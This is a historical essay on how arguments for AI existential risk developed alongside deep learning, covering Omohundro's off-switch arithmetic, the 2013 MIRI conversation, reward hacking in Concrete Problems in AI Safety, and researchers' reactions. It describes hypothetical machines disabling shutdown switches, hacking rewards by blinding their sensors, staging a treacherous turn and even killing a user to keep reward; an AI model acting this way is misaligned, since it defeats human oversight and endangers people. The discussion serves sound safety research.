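Matching human intelligence does not automatically make a machine dangerous, so people who predicted that deep learning would both reach human-level intelligence and endanger humanity needed a separate argument for the danger. They took most of it from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others, who had developed it without any particular kind of machine in mind. They added some reasons of their own, based on how people train neural networks and on the rivalry between developers.

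### The argument in steps

The inherited argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not determine goals. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis: an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal.
2. People will probably fail to give a machine the goals they mean to give it, because human values are complicated and nobody has managed to state them precisely.
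3. Almost any goal leads to the same instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on and getting more resources.
4. A machine far more capable than people will pursue these subgoals more effectively than people can stop it.

If all four are true, such a machine would probably take things that people need in order to live, without hating anyone.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) gives an example of how a well-meant goal can fail. A machine whose goal was to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply.

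The claim about subgoals comes mainly from a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and a little arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose a machine expects to achieve an amount G of its goal if it keeps running, and nothing if someone switches it off. The chance that someone will do so is q. If the machine leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − q)G. If it disables the switch at a cost of c, it can expect G − c. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever

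qG > c

The argument treats the goal only as a quantity, so the result is the same whether the machine cures malaria or makes paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal. But it holds only if the machine plans ahead, knows about the off switch, and has a goal that depends on what happens after someone presses it. Deep Blue planned many moves ahead, but it could not represent anything outside the chessboard, including an off switch.

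The claim that people could not stop the machine depends partly on speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy list three ways AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. A breakthrough might let them run on much less hardware, they might design faster hardware for themselves, or they might become good enough at programming to improve their own software quickly. Legg's Halloween Scenario is a less exotic version, in which researchers move a promising program to a much faster computer.

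### What neural networks added

A training algorithm set AlexNet's 60 million weights. A programmer can find out what a conventional program will do by reading it, but reading a trained network's weights reveals very little. A contributor to Edge expected the first AGIs to consist of parts that barely worked together, many of them opaque deep learning systems, and predicted that they would be "insane". Evolution had tested human minds in harsh environments over a very long time, but the first AGIs would have had no such test. However, the contributor put the chance of AGI within thirty years at only about 10%.

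Training also minimises an error formula or maximises a score that only roughly matches what the developer wants. This makes opacity more serious, because developers have more need to read a network's goal when the score is imperfect, and reading it would let them correct the score.

The last reason was competition between companies and governments, which Krueger stressed in an email in early 2015. Muehlhauser had already explained in October 2013 why this might lead rushed developers to choose the design they understood least. He thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a system designed for safety from the start.

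### The conversation of October 2013

Muehlhauser was speaking at the meeting where he and Yudkowsky defended MIRI's strategy to Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is 62 pages long. MIRI edited and paraphrased it, so its wording is not always exact. The five mostly discussed AI in general and mentioned neural networks only occasionally.

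Neither Amodei nor Yudkowsky thought a neural network was dangerous just because nobody could read it. Amodei asked early on whether an opaque component makes a whole system unsafe. He imagined that within 10 or 20 years Google might sell a vision system that had learned statistically, like a neural network, and was about as good as the human visual cortex. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put it into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as it only formed beliefs and did not choose actions. He worried more about opaque components that controlled a machine's own thinking. He considered existing machine learning fine at its current power, but not if someone ran it on a computer the size of the moon.

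Yudkowsky described an AI that at first can make people smile only by making them happy, and does so 10,000 times. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought its model of the world must be very brittle. They doubted that a machine with such a crude idea of happiness could ever become powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the machine had always understood the difference between happiness and smiles, and that the programmers had made the mistake of inferring its goal from its good behaviour.

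He explained that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which a machine can notice and correct. If a tenth of its goals are wrong, he said, no prediction fails, and the other nine tenths give it no reason to change the wrong ones. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might still go together, since many potentially world-ending AIs would make some cruder mistake first. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can work without being safe, even though it must work to be safe.

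Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, because the objection was about the machine's knowledge and his example was about its goals. But his example assumes that a single goal governs the whole machine. He thought an AI could begin as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with something like a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Steinhardt disagreed, and Amodei confirmed that he did too. Their disagreement is important for neural networks because a trained network resembles the soup much more than the agent. They changed the subject before anyone argued the point.

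They then discussed whether people could build an AI that only answered questions. Steinhardt described a system that would turn an English question into a formal query and return the answer from a database. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, which all five approved, he and Amodei found such a system relatively plausible, while Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build. Their positions are closer together in the transcript. Yudkowsky said a question-answering AI without goals might be possible, but would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. He expected people to build AGI with the help of earlier AIs, and did not see how a system without goals could help design anything. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed to compilers and proof assistants, which already help programmers. Amodei concluded that they disagreed only about how hard the system would be to build and how long it would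 take. Steinhardt thought building it was trickier than Amodei believed, but less hopeless than Yudkowsky believed.

Yudkowsky thought that a machine that only gave advice could also be dangerous. He imagined people asking one how to make proteins that would cure malaria. In his example, the machine's design includes a second, smaller AI under a harmless label, and people build it because the explanation is too long to follow. Amodei thought that tools for printing out the machine's internal state should catch this, because the machine's predictions would differ with and without the extra part. Yudkowsky compared such fixes to whack-a-mole, with a hundred instrumental subgoals popping up in turn.

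Amodei also said that people could always switch such a machine off. Yudkowsky asked what they would do if it warned them that tiny robots would consume the Earth in 19 years if they did. Amodei replied that he would switch it off anyway, because nobody should have that much confidence in its values and honesty.

Amodei called transparency the "linchpin" of the debate. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, it would be because people could understand what machines were doing. He was pessimistic because AI researchers had always looked first for methods that worked and only later for explanations. A year after AlexNet, he also thought neural networks had lost out to other methods. Steinhardt corrected him, calling them "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky regarded deep belief networks as a separate and more transparent development.

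Amodei accepted that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence was logically possible, and he thought it dangerous for an AI to include people's reactions to it in its plans. His doubts were about how likely the particular failures were and whether people would notice them in time.

The group also disagreed about what work would be useful. Yudkowsky wanted mathematical problems precise enough for others to start on. One was to design an agent that can modify itself but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a fixed rule that the program must stop whenever a certain input changes. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could leave the rule in place and block the button with its hand. Steinhardt accepted this, but thought researchers would have to solve several other problems before they could make progress on it. He was more interested in how a machine could learn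 what people want, for example by watching someone drive and working out which roads they prefer.

Karnofsky thought the philosophical problems were so hard that people should wait for better AI tools to help with them. He also wanted MIRI to recruit academics who worked on AI. Amodei thought academics would work on the problems if someone described them in plain English and explained why they mattered.

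### A cleaning robot that covers its camera

Less than three years later, Amodei and Steinhardt helped to write such a description. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) sorts possible accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, and illustrates them with a cleaning robot. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper, complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. The paper covers five problems:

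- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it finds a loophole in the formula that scores its work.
- **Scalable oversight:** people can check only a small part of what it does.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries something new, with very bad results.
- **Distributional shift:** it meets surroundings unlike those in its training.

Reward hacking is the problem closest to what people feared in 2013. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines it as an easy solution that satisfies the designer's formula but defeats its purpose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells the example of a cleaning robot, which in this version might knock a towel over itself so that it cannot see any mess.

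Suppose a room contains ten messes, a robot takes a minute to clean up each one, and at the end of every minute it loses a point for each mess visible to its camera. The robot would lose 9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0 = 45 points if it cleaned the room properly, but none if it spent the first minute covering its camera.

The designer wanted fewer messes in the room but scored the robot on the messes its camera showed. The two counts match until the robot can interfere with its camera, so tests on a less capable robot would not reveal the problem. The designer could deduct points for covering the camera, but the robot could then face a blank wall. If the designer instead awarded points for each mess removed, the robot could make new messes to remove.

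*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. In 2013, Amodei and Steinhardt had thought the machine in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example was too badly designed to become powerful. The paper they later wrote with others is much closer to Yudkowsky's view, because in it the danger increases with the machine's ability. Distributional shift, another problem in the paper, also resembles his warning that a machine might behave well in 10,000 trials and then badly when its circumstances changed.

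The new framing made the problems easier to work on. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that a designer could not list a penalty for every kind of "vase". However, it also describes a later set of simulated test environments where a program must reach a goal without doing anything irreversible. Google Research said the five problems were minor at the time but would matter for future systems. Since none of them requires a superintelligence, researchers could study them in ordinary programs, though this work could not show whether a superintelligence would take over.

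### From possible to likely

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI through an open-source project called OpenCog, expected it within one or two decades and agreed that it might be an existential risk. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he complained that he could find no clear argument for the institute's much stronger claim that AGI would probably end the human race.

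Goertzel developed the objection in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody worries about it. Similarly, he argued, a superintelligence could in principle have any goal, but people need to know which goals real machines are likely to have. People will design, teach and work with these machines, so the machines will not be random samples from all possible minds. Bostrom had claimed only that a "broad spectrum" of agents would pursue the instrumental subgoals, and Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of them or 0.01%.

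Goertzel had already debated much of this with Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Muehlhauser argued that intelligent systems make plans instead of following fixed rules, so a good planner will discover the useful subgoals and find ways around any rules against them. Goertzel doubted that a superintelligence would keep a goal as stupid as calculating the digits of pi, though one reader noted that some people already devote their lives to pi. Muehlhauser did not see why a superintelligence would consider its own goal stupid, since changing that goal would make the system less likely to achieve it.

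Muehlhauser's reply supports the step from goals to subgoals, at least for machines that plan, but gives much weaker support for the claim that the goals will be bad. Goertzel was right that a machine trained by people is not a random mind. But training only tests behaviour in the situations it covers, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations, as the cleaning robot illustrates. Human teaching should make good goals more likely, but nobody could say by how much. Goertzel admitted that his confidence in a well-raised OpenCog was stronger than his arguments for it. Krueger also wrote in 2015 that nobody had proved that an AI would seek power and survival by default, and Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" reflects the same uncertainty.

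The Edge contributor thought that even 99% confidence in the safety of AGI would be too little, because nobody would have built the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, if it had a 1% chance of creating black holes that consumed the world. Leaving the collider unbuilt would not have endangered the world, but Goertzel thought that AGI might protect humanity from engineered diseases and other new weapons, in which case delaying it would be risky too. The case for caution therefore depends on how these dangers compare, which both sides were guessing at.

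### Does the machine have to maximise a reward?

Goertzel's other main objection was that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated every intelligent system as a reward maximiser. He thought their examples of goals going wrong applied only to simple designs of that kind. People have goals, but these change constantly and explain only part of what they do. Even OpenCog, which had explicit goals, was only loosely guided by them. He expected an AGI to outgrow its first goals, much as a child's interests change.

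He also thought machines that tried to preserve themselves and their goals would lose any competition with machines free to build very different and more powerful successors. This is a reasonable criticism of Omohundro, but it is hardly reassuring, because the winners would be powerful machines that had dropped whatever goals people gave them.

Deep learning fits the assumption only in part. DeepMind's Atari program learned from a score, but a network that sorts photographs does not act at all. Even when a network learns from rewards, training keeps the weights that scored well, which does not guarantee that the finished network has reward, or anything else, as its goal. Goertzel's objection is therefore strong against the literal reward maximiser but weaker against Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine, whose programmers never knew its goal and had only watched it behave well.

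A machine that maximises its reward by fooling its own sensors could still be dangerous. Another reader of the 2012 debate pointed out that a machine knows the world only through its sensors, so one built to maximise paperclips might settle for a single paperclip in a box of mirrors. This might make it less dangerous, but a robot under a towel would lose points if someone removed the towel, so it has the same reason to prevent this as to disable an off switch. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that AIXI, the ideal agent Legg had studied, would kill its user to hold down its own reward button.

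Bostrom feared a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel proposed experiments with less intelligent systems to find out when such behaviour appears. These experiments might miss any dangerous goals that appear only in very capable machines, but they could at least produce evidence.

### Replacement without a takeover

Krueger also feared that competition would lead people to replace themselves bit by bit, a danger that does not depend on the machine's goals. He recalls worrying, even before he learned about deep learning, that algorithms with no real understanding would be good enough and cheap enough to decide who got a job or a place at a good school.

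Sotala and Yampolskiy give a fuller economic version. Once a machine does a job about as well as a person, an employer may save money by buying it. Older AI systems needed expensive redesign for each new task, which protected many jobs, but an AGI could learn new tasks without being redesigned. As machines took over the routine work, the remaining jobs would increasingly require adaptability, so the reward for building an AGI would grow. People would hand over more and more decisions and would eventually find it very hard to take those decisions back, even if the machines stopped serving them well.

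Some of this had already begun. In 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their long-range strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall in the stock market that happened too fast for human supervisors to react.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Driving force | The machine's own subgoals | Cost and competition |
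| Ability required | Far above human | Roughly human, at a lower price |
| How people lose control | Quickly, against their will | One decision at a time, often by choice |
| Warning | Possibly none | Years, in plain view |
| Main doubt | Whether machines would have such goals | Whether people would let it continue |

Gradual replacement avoids most of Goertzel's objections because it doesn't require an AI to have a stupid goal or maximise reward. Its weakness is that people would have many chances to stop it. Krueger thought they might not use them, because competition keeps people doing things that make them worse off, and famines and climate change happen even though nobody wants them. In his 2015 email he called competition a natural phenomenon and was not sure what anyone could do about it. But governments sometimes restrain competition, and Karnofsky argued in 2013 that they had cooperated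 over dangerous technologies before.

People also disagreed about whether such a change would be a catastrophe. Goertzel and Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so that humanity would develop into something new. On that view, a world run by AI might be a success rather than an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

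## Why did other writers on AI risk doubt deep learning?

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell did more than anyone else to publicise AI risk before 2017. Unlike Legg, they did not link the danger to neural networks. Yudkowsky wrote the most about neural networks of the three, and he openly disliked them.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In June 2006 Yudkowsky was arguing by email with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted to use reinforcement learning to make a superintelligence value human happiness. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that by his model of intelligence, reinforcement learning was "not, in fact, adequate to intelligence". He did not say what was missing. He expected Hibbard to reply that any extra ingredient was already part of reinforcement learning, which makes his claim hard to test.

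He wrote much more about safety, and gave an early version of the smiley-face example he used in 2013. Suppose someone trains an AI with three pictures of smiling people, labelled as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad. The AI later becomes superintelligent and comes across tiny molecular smiley faces. At least two rules fit all fifteen training pictures:

- a picture is good if it shows a person smiling;
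- a picture is good if it shows anything shaped like a smile.

The AI can easily tell a smiley face from a person, but the new pictures don't show which rule the trainer had in mind, and more computing power can't supply that information. Yudkowsky compared this to a well-known, possibly apocryphal story about a US Army network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect cloudy days. He thought a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same examples.

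Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network, in which signals pass only from input to output. He saw reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. He was right that the framework is broader, and this weakens Yudkowsky's claim about intelligence. But the problem with the smiley faces affects any machine that learns its goals from examples, whatever the algorithm.

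Yudkowsky returned to neural networks in a series of blog posts in late 2008. In one post, he complained that supporters of neural networks had marketed them as a rebellion against logic. People had concluded that networks must be the answer because logic-based AI had failed for decades, but he argued that even ten thousand failures of one method don't show that another will succeed. He added that networks had also been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. He did not favour the old logic-based programs either, and thought they would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer the size of the moon.

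The next day, in *Failure By Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky attacked the argument that neural networks would be intelligent because they resembled the brain. He asked why people compared them to a human brain and not to an earthworm's. He thought a network trained by backpropagation resembled a brain about as closely as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains might work well because evolution had spent so long improving them, and that they might be made of neurons only because evolution had nothing better to build with. He also gave the example of early inventors whose machines copied the flapping of birds' wings and failed to fly.

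This was also an objection to forecasts like Moravec's and Legg's. Yudkowsky imagined someone who calculates that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, buys a computer that fast and expects intelligence to emerge. He asked whether that person could explain, without mentioning brains, why computing power should produce intelligence. The Wright brothers could explain lift to someone who had never seen a bird, but nobody in 2008 could give a comparable explanation for neural networks, so he was right that the analogy to the brain did not prove they would work. But as several of his readers replied, an analogy can still be a good reason to try something.

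Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (December 2008) recounted a conversation with a man who asked whether Yudkowsky was using neural networks. "I think emphatically not," Yudkowsky answered. The man said neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him this was bad, because people who don't know how their AI works have no grounds to expect a good outcome.

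He went on to list five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

1. run the best neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain;
2. wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet;
3. program in a huge number of common-sense facts;
4. copy a brain part by part;
5. evolve an intelligence with an enormous amount of computing power.

He said that the last two would eventually work. He did not say the same about neural networks, though he conceded that believing in any of these methods was "not necessarily false".

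### The dispute over what he believed

After language models succeeded, Yudkowsky's readers argued about these posts. His defenders say he never denied neural networks could work. In their view, he mainly objected that networks were too opaque to make safe, and his only mistake was about timing, which nearly everyone else who looked at networks in 2008 also got wrong. He wrote in November that backpropagation works well in practice on a wide range of problems, and in the December conversation he didn't dispute that networks solve problems.

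Their best evidence is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote that neural networks are opaque, that nobody can easily change this, and that their developers had not been thinking about Friendly AI. In his "nightmare scenario", powerful, publicly available techniques combine to produce an unfriendly AI, and researchers would have to redo three decades of work to build a friendly one. This scenario assumes that opaque methods might succeed.

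His critics think he expected networks to fail. They point to his different treatment of the five methods, to a comment in which he called himself "no fan of neurons", and to his belief that an engineer needs a theory of intelligence much as an aircraft designer needs a theory of lift. One critic's counterexample is the Montgolfier brothers, who built balloons that flew even though they wrongly thought the lift came from smoke rather than heat. A reader of a 2012 reposting, *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, had already made a similar objection, that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though nobody understands them.

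His writings as a whole suggest that he thought neural networks were unlikely to produce general intelligence unless someone first understood intelligence much better, and that they would be dangerous if they did. Neither side's summary fits everything he wrote. "Wrong only about timing" leaves out the 2006 email, in which he said that reinforcement learning was inadequate, and doesn't match the tone of the posts. "Thought they would not work" is too strong, because he also described how they might combine into a disaster.

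Some defenders add that he might have kept a more optimistic view of networks to himself to avoid encouraging people to build them. Nobody has produced evidence for this. He could have recorded such a prediction secretly by publishing its hash, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the text but can later prove that it already existed.

Yudkowsky later wrote, around 2021, that he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how simple an architecture could be and still generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach would. He agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

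Here he concedes a point about how far the method can go as well as about timing, which counts against his defenders. But transformers did not exist in 2008, so the concession doesn't establish what he thought about networks then. He has also credited Hassabis with predicting that deep learning would work at all, and Amodei with predicting that adding layers would be enough to produce GPT-2 and GPT-3.

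### Bostrom's several routes

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* did not depend on neural networks succeeding. In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) listed the routes it covers besides AI: emulations of human brains running at high speed, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and large networks of people and machines. Bostrom considered AI the most plausible route. He cited general advantages of software, which people can copy, edit and give more memory or processing power. A brain emulation would share many of these advantages without anyone having to invent an intelligent program. Brundage's summary of the argument did not mention deep learning.

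Bostrom's account of how fast a machine might improve is just as general:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the machine more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. At first people supply the effort. Past a "crossover point", the machine supplies most of it. If its contribution is proportional to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays at a constant r, then

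dI/dt = cI ÷ r

where c is another constant. The machine's intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a steady rate. The result depends on how recalcitrance changes, which nobody knew, and not on whether the machine is a neural network or an emulated brain.

Brundage reported two equally general objections. Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster, which casts doubt on the link between effort and improvement.

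However, one part of the argument fits neural networks badly. Brundage explained Bostrom's orthogonality thesis by writing that an AI's designers control its motivations and can mix and match its knowledge, thought processes and goals. This would be true of a machine with a separate component for each. But training a network like AlexNet adjusts all the weights together, and no particular weight contains a goal that a designer could replace. Bostrom's conclusion that goals need great care still applies, but a developer who trains a network has much less direct control over them than Brundage's description implies.

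### Russell's warnings

Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider because he co-wrote the main AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He first raised the risk publicly in 2013, on a panel at a major AI conference. In April 2014, a few months before Bostrom's book came out, he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

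Russell's explanation of the danger did not depend on any one technique. Later in 2014 he wrote that a system that optimises some quantities and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extreme values, which is disastrous if people care about them. This applies to hand-written planners as well as trained networks.

He did not think deep learning would be enough for AGI. In an interview published in 2018, after the period covered here, he correctly described AlphaGo as a hybrid of deep learning and traditional search, and he expected that AGI would need several more conceptual breakthroughs. He did not know when these would come, so he could take the risk seriously without forecasting that AGI was near.

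### What AlphaGo changed

AlphaGo surprised Yudkowsky, who had bet against such fast progress and lost money. During the match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, which focused on how close the games looked to human players before AlphaGo won. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the way it lost had partly invalidated what he had written.

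AlphaGo Zero, a stronger version of AlphaGo, appeared in October 2017. It used one network instead of two and learned without hand-designed features or human games. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and became superhuman after playing against itself for three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) used it to reopen his argument with Hanson about whether there would be a sudden improvement in AI, which they called "foom".

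As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson had expected progress to be gradual because a capable AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter more than either. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and it played better without it. Yudkowsky had also expected sudden progress to come mainly from machines improving themselves, but within about two years Go programs went from posing no serious threat to professionals to playing far better than any human, without any self-improvement of that kind. He concluded that events had been more extreme than his own side of the debate had predicted.

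Hanson replied that one capable Go program built around one simple tool is not much evidence either way. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a program can practise Go against itself, but noted that people had needed centuries to learn the game.

AlphaGo did not convince him that deep learning would lead to AGI, but it did change his estimate of how fast a method could improve once it worked. He still wrote that humans do something that AlphaGo obviously doesn't, and that this makes them far more general. Recollections of the mood at MIRI differ. One person who was in its office the week of the AlphaGo news recalls that staff thought it confirmed what they had been telling everyone, while another visitor remembers surprise that it had happened before the 2020s.

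### Christiano's "prosaic" AI

Paul Christiano gave a more direct reason to study neural networks in his November 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He defined prosaic AGI as AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce the fast, unreflective part of human thinking, and that simple additions such as memory and attention could supply much of the rest. People might then train the whole system to human level with some mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation.

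Christiano claimed only that AGI might need no new ideas, but he thought this possibility was enough to make the case a priority. AGI could then arrive fairly soon, and building it might teach its makers nothing that would help them control it. Safety researchers could also start immediately, because they could run experiments on existing techniques. Christiano proposed that they assume AGI will work like the machines they already have. This was one answer to the chicken-and-egg problem Legg described in 2011, that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it will work.

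Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that building AGI without understanding it would be dangerous. Yudkowsky concluded that people should understand intelligence first, but Christiano thought they might not wait, so somebody had to find safety methods that work on systems nobody fully understands.

Yudkowsky noticed that Christiano's proposal, capability amplification, resembles the way AlphaGo Zero learned. AlphaGo Zero's network played better when it looked many moves ahead than when it chose a move immediately. Training taught the network to choose immediately the move it would have chosen after looking ahead, and the process then repeated with the improved network. Christiano hoped to use a person in place of the search. A person with several AI assistants can answer harder questions than one assistant can, so developers could train the next assistant to imitate the whole team. But unlike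 in Go, where the rules determine who has won, a team's answer to a hard question may be wrong without anyone noticing.

Other researchers were also turning to the safety of machine learning. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a new MIRI research agenda on machine learning systems came out, and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. To see this work as worthwhile, researchers only had to think, as Christiano did, that deep learning might lead to AGI.

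### The cost of the earlier doubt

Before then, MIRI had mostly studied idealised agents. The shutdown-button problem that Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 assumes a machine with a definite goal that can examine and rewrite its own program. A large network trained on text has no explicit goal written into it, and neither it nor its developers can interpret its weights. A proof about the idealised agent may still reveal a general difficulty, but it doesn't show developers how to train or test a real network.

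The visitor who remembers surprise at MIRI also recalls that its researchers paid little attention to the best neural network algorithms of the time. The visitor thinks a more open-minded MIRI could have produced some of DeepMind's later theoretical work on how to recognise when a trained system is an agent. This is a guess, and the doubt probably held back little research before 2012, since MIRI had few staff and nobody in 2008 could have experimented on anything like a modern language model. It held back more after AlexNet, when researchers could have begun testing their ideas on networks that worked.

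Yudkowsky had a good reason for starting early on theory. Backpropagation came 17 years after the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1957, even though he thought it looked obvious in hindsight. He argued that if such an easy step took so long, people who expected AGI in 30 years could not safely put off work on Friendly AI. But the same reasoning implies that a complete theory of intelligence might take far longer than 30 years, so it was risky to count on having one before somebody built AGI by trial and error.

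His defenders say that his safety objections to neural networks still hold. Researchers who study the inside of these networks still said in 2023 that they did not know how the networks work, and his example of the smiley faces applies to any network that learns from labelled pictures. Critics answer that preferring more transparent designs was not much use if none of them could ever have worked. By 2017 neither MIRI nor anyone else had a transparent design that came close to AGI.

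## How did machine learning researchers respond?

Few machine learning researchers had discussed existential risk before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Those who expected AGI mostly kept quiet about it, and those who spoke up were likely to seem odd to their colleagues.

### The fear of looking like a crank

In the comments under his December 2009 forecast, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and left AGI out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank" by other academics. If he was right, the papers of the time understate how many people were working towards AGI, though it is unclear by how much.

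Legg got a similar reaction from many of the job applicants he talked to at DeepMind. Looking back in 2023, he told TIME that Hinton and Bengio had both thought his date "pretty crazy". Those two had more faith in neural networks than almost anyone, so their doubts about his date cannot have come from doubts about neural networks.

Researchers' embarrassment about artificial general intelligence dated from the failure of early promises to build thinking machines, after which the term "AI" became what Bostrom called an "unwanted epithet" among academics and their funders. Researchers turned to smaller problems such as vision and speech, and left speculation about whole minds to outsiders. Bostrom told The New Yorker that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away because they did not want to be mistaken for them.

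The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, looked at the question once in this period. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who became its president in 2007, had been friendly with I. J. Good and remembered him calling many of his own ideas "partly baked". Horvitz thought even low-probability disasters were worth examining, so in 2009 he brought researchers together at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetics.

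Most of the researchers were sceptical of the intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, a co-organiser of the meeting, summed up the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". They did not know what intelligence was, whether it had an upper limit, or whether a program could rewrite itself without breaking. David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, thought it would be hubris to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. But the group preferred to focus on near-term concerns, and some members worried that the meeting would cause unfounded alarm.

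### Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger kept his views on superhuman AI to himself when he joined Bengio's group in 2013. In his newsletter, The Real AI, he recalls that the subject first came up over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen once it existed. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and that anything after that was hard to predict. He meant that such an AI would want to colonise the universe and would find a better use for the planet's matter. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, though researchers in other fields might have reacted the same way.

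Bostrom's book made the subject harder to avoid. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and newspapers repeated simplified versions of its argument. In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a profile of Bostrom for The New Yorker, Raffi Khatchadourian reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from more immediate problems. Krueger remembers that the coverage annoyed virtually all AI researchers. He thinks they took up the topic only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

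In early 2015, Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger, then sent the interview to his research group's mailing list with an article about an open letter on AI safety. Krueger replied at once with an email that sided mostly with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, with 21 from Krueger, 11 from Bengio and 34 from the rest of the group.

In his first email, Krueger complained that the research document published with the open letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He quoted a passage on why a machine with a task would avoid being shut down, and pointed out that nobody had yet designed a shutdown button that such a machine would leave alone. He also wrote that the study of these risks was quickly becoming a reputable field.

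Krueger reproduces that email in full but none of Bengio's replies, so Bengio's side of the argument comes only from Krueger's memory. He recalls Bengio saying that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction", and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. The whale example is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that enough hardware guarantees intelligence, but not to people like Legg, who thought a machine would also need the right algorithms. Bengio may have made better arguments that Krueger has forgotten.

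### The open letter of January 2015

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded. For three days from 2 January 2015, about 70 researchers met at a hotel in Puerto Rico with no reporters present. Tegmark later joked that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting produced the letter, which was a short call for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a longer document of research priorities.

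*Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, a blog post from May 2015, lists Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Horvitz and Sutskever among the letter's signatories. Their signatures are weak evidence of what they thought about extinction, because the letter mentioned only "potential pitfalls" and superintelligence came up only in a section of the longer document.

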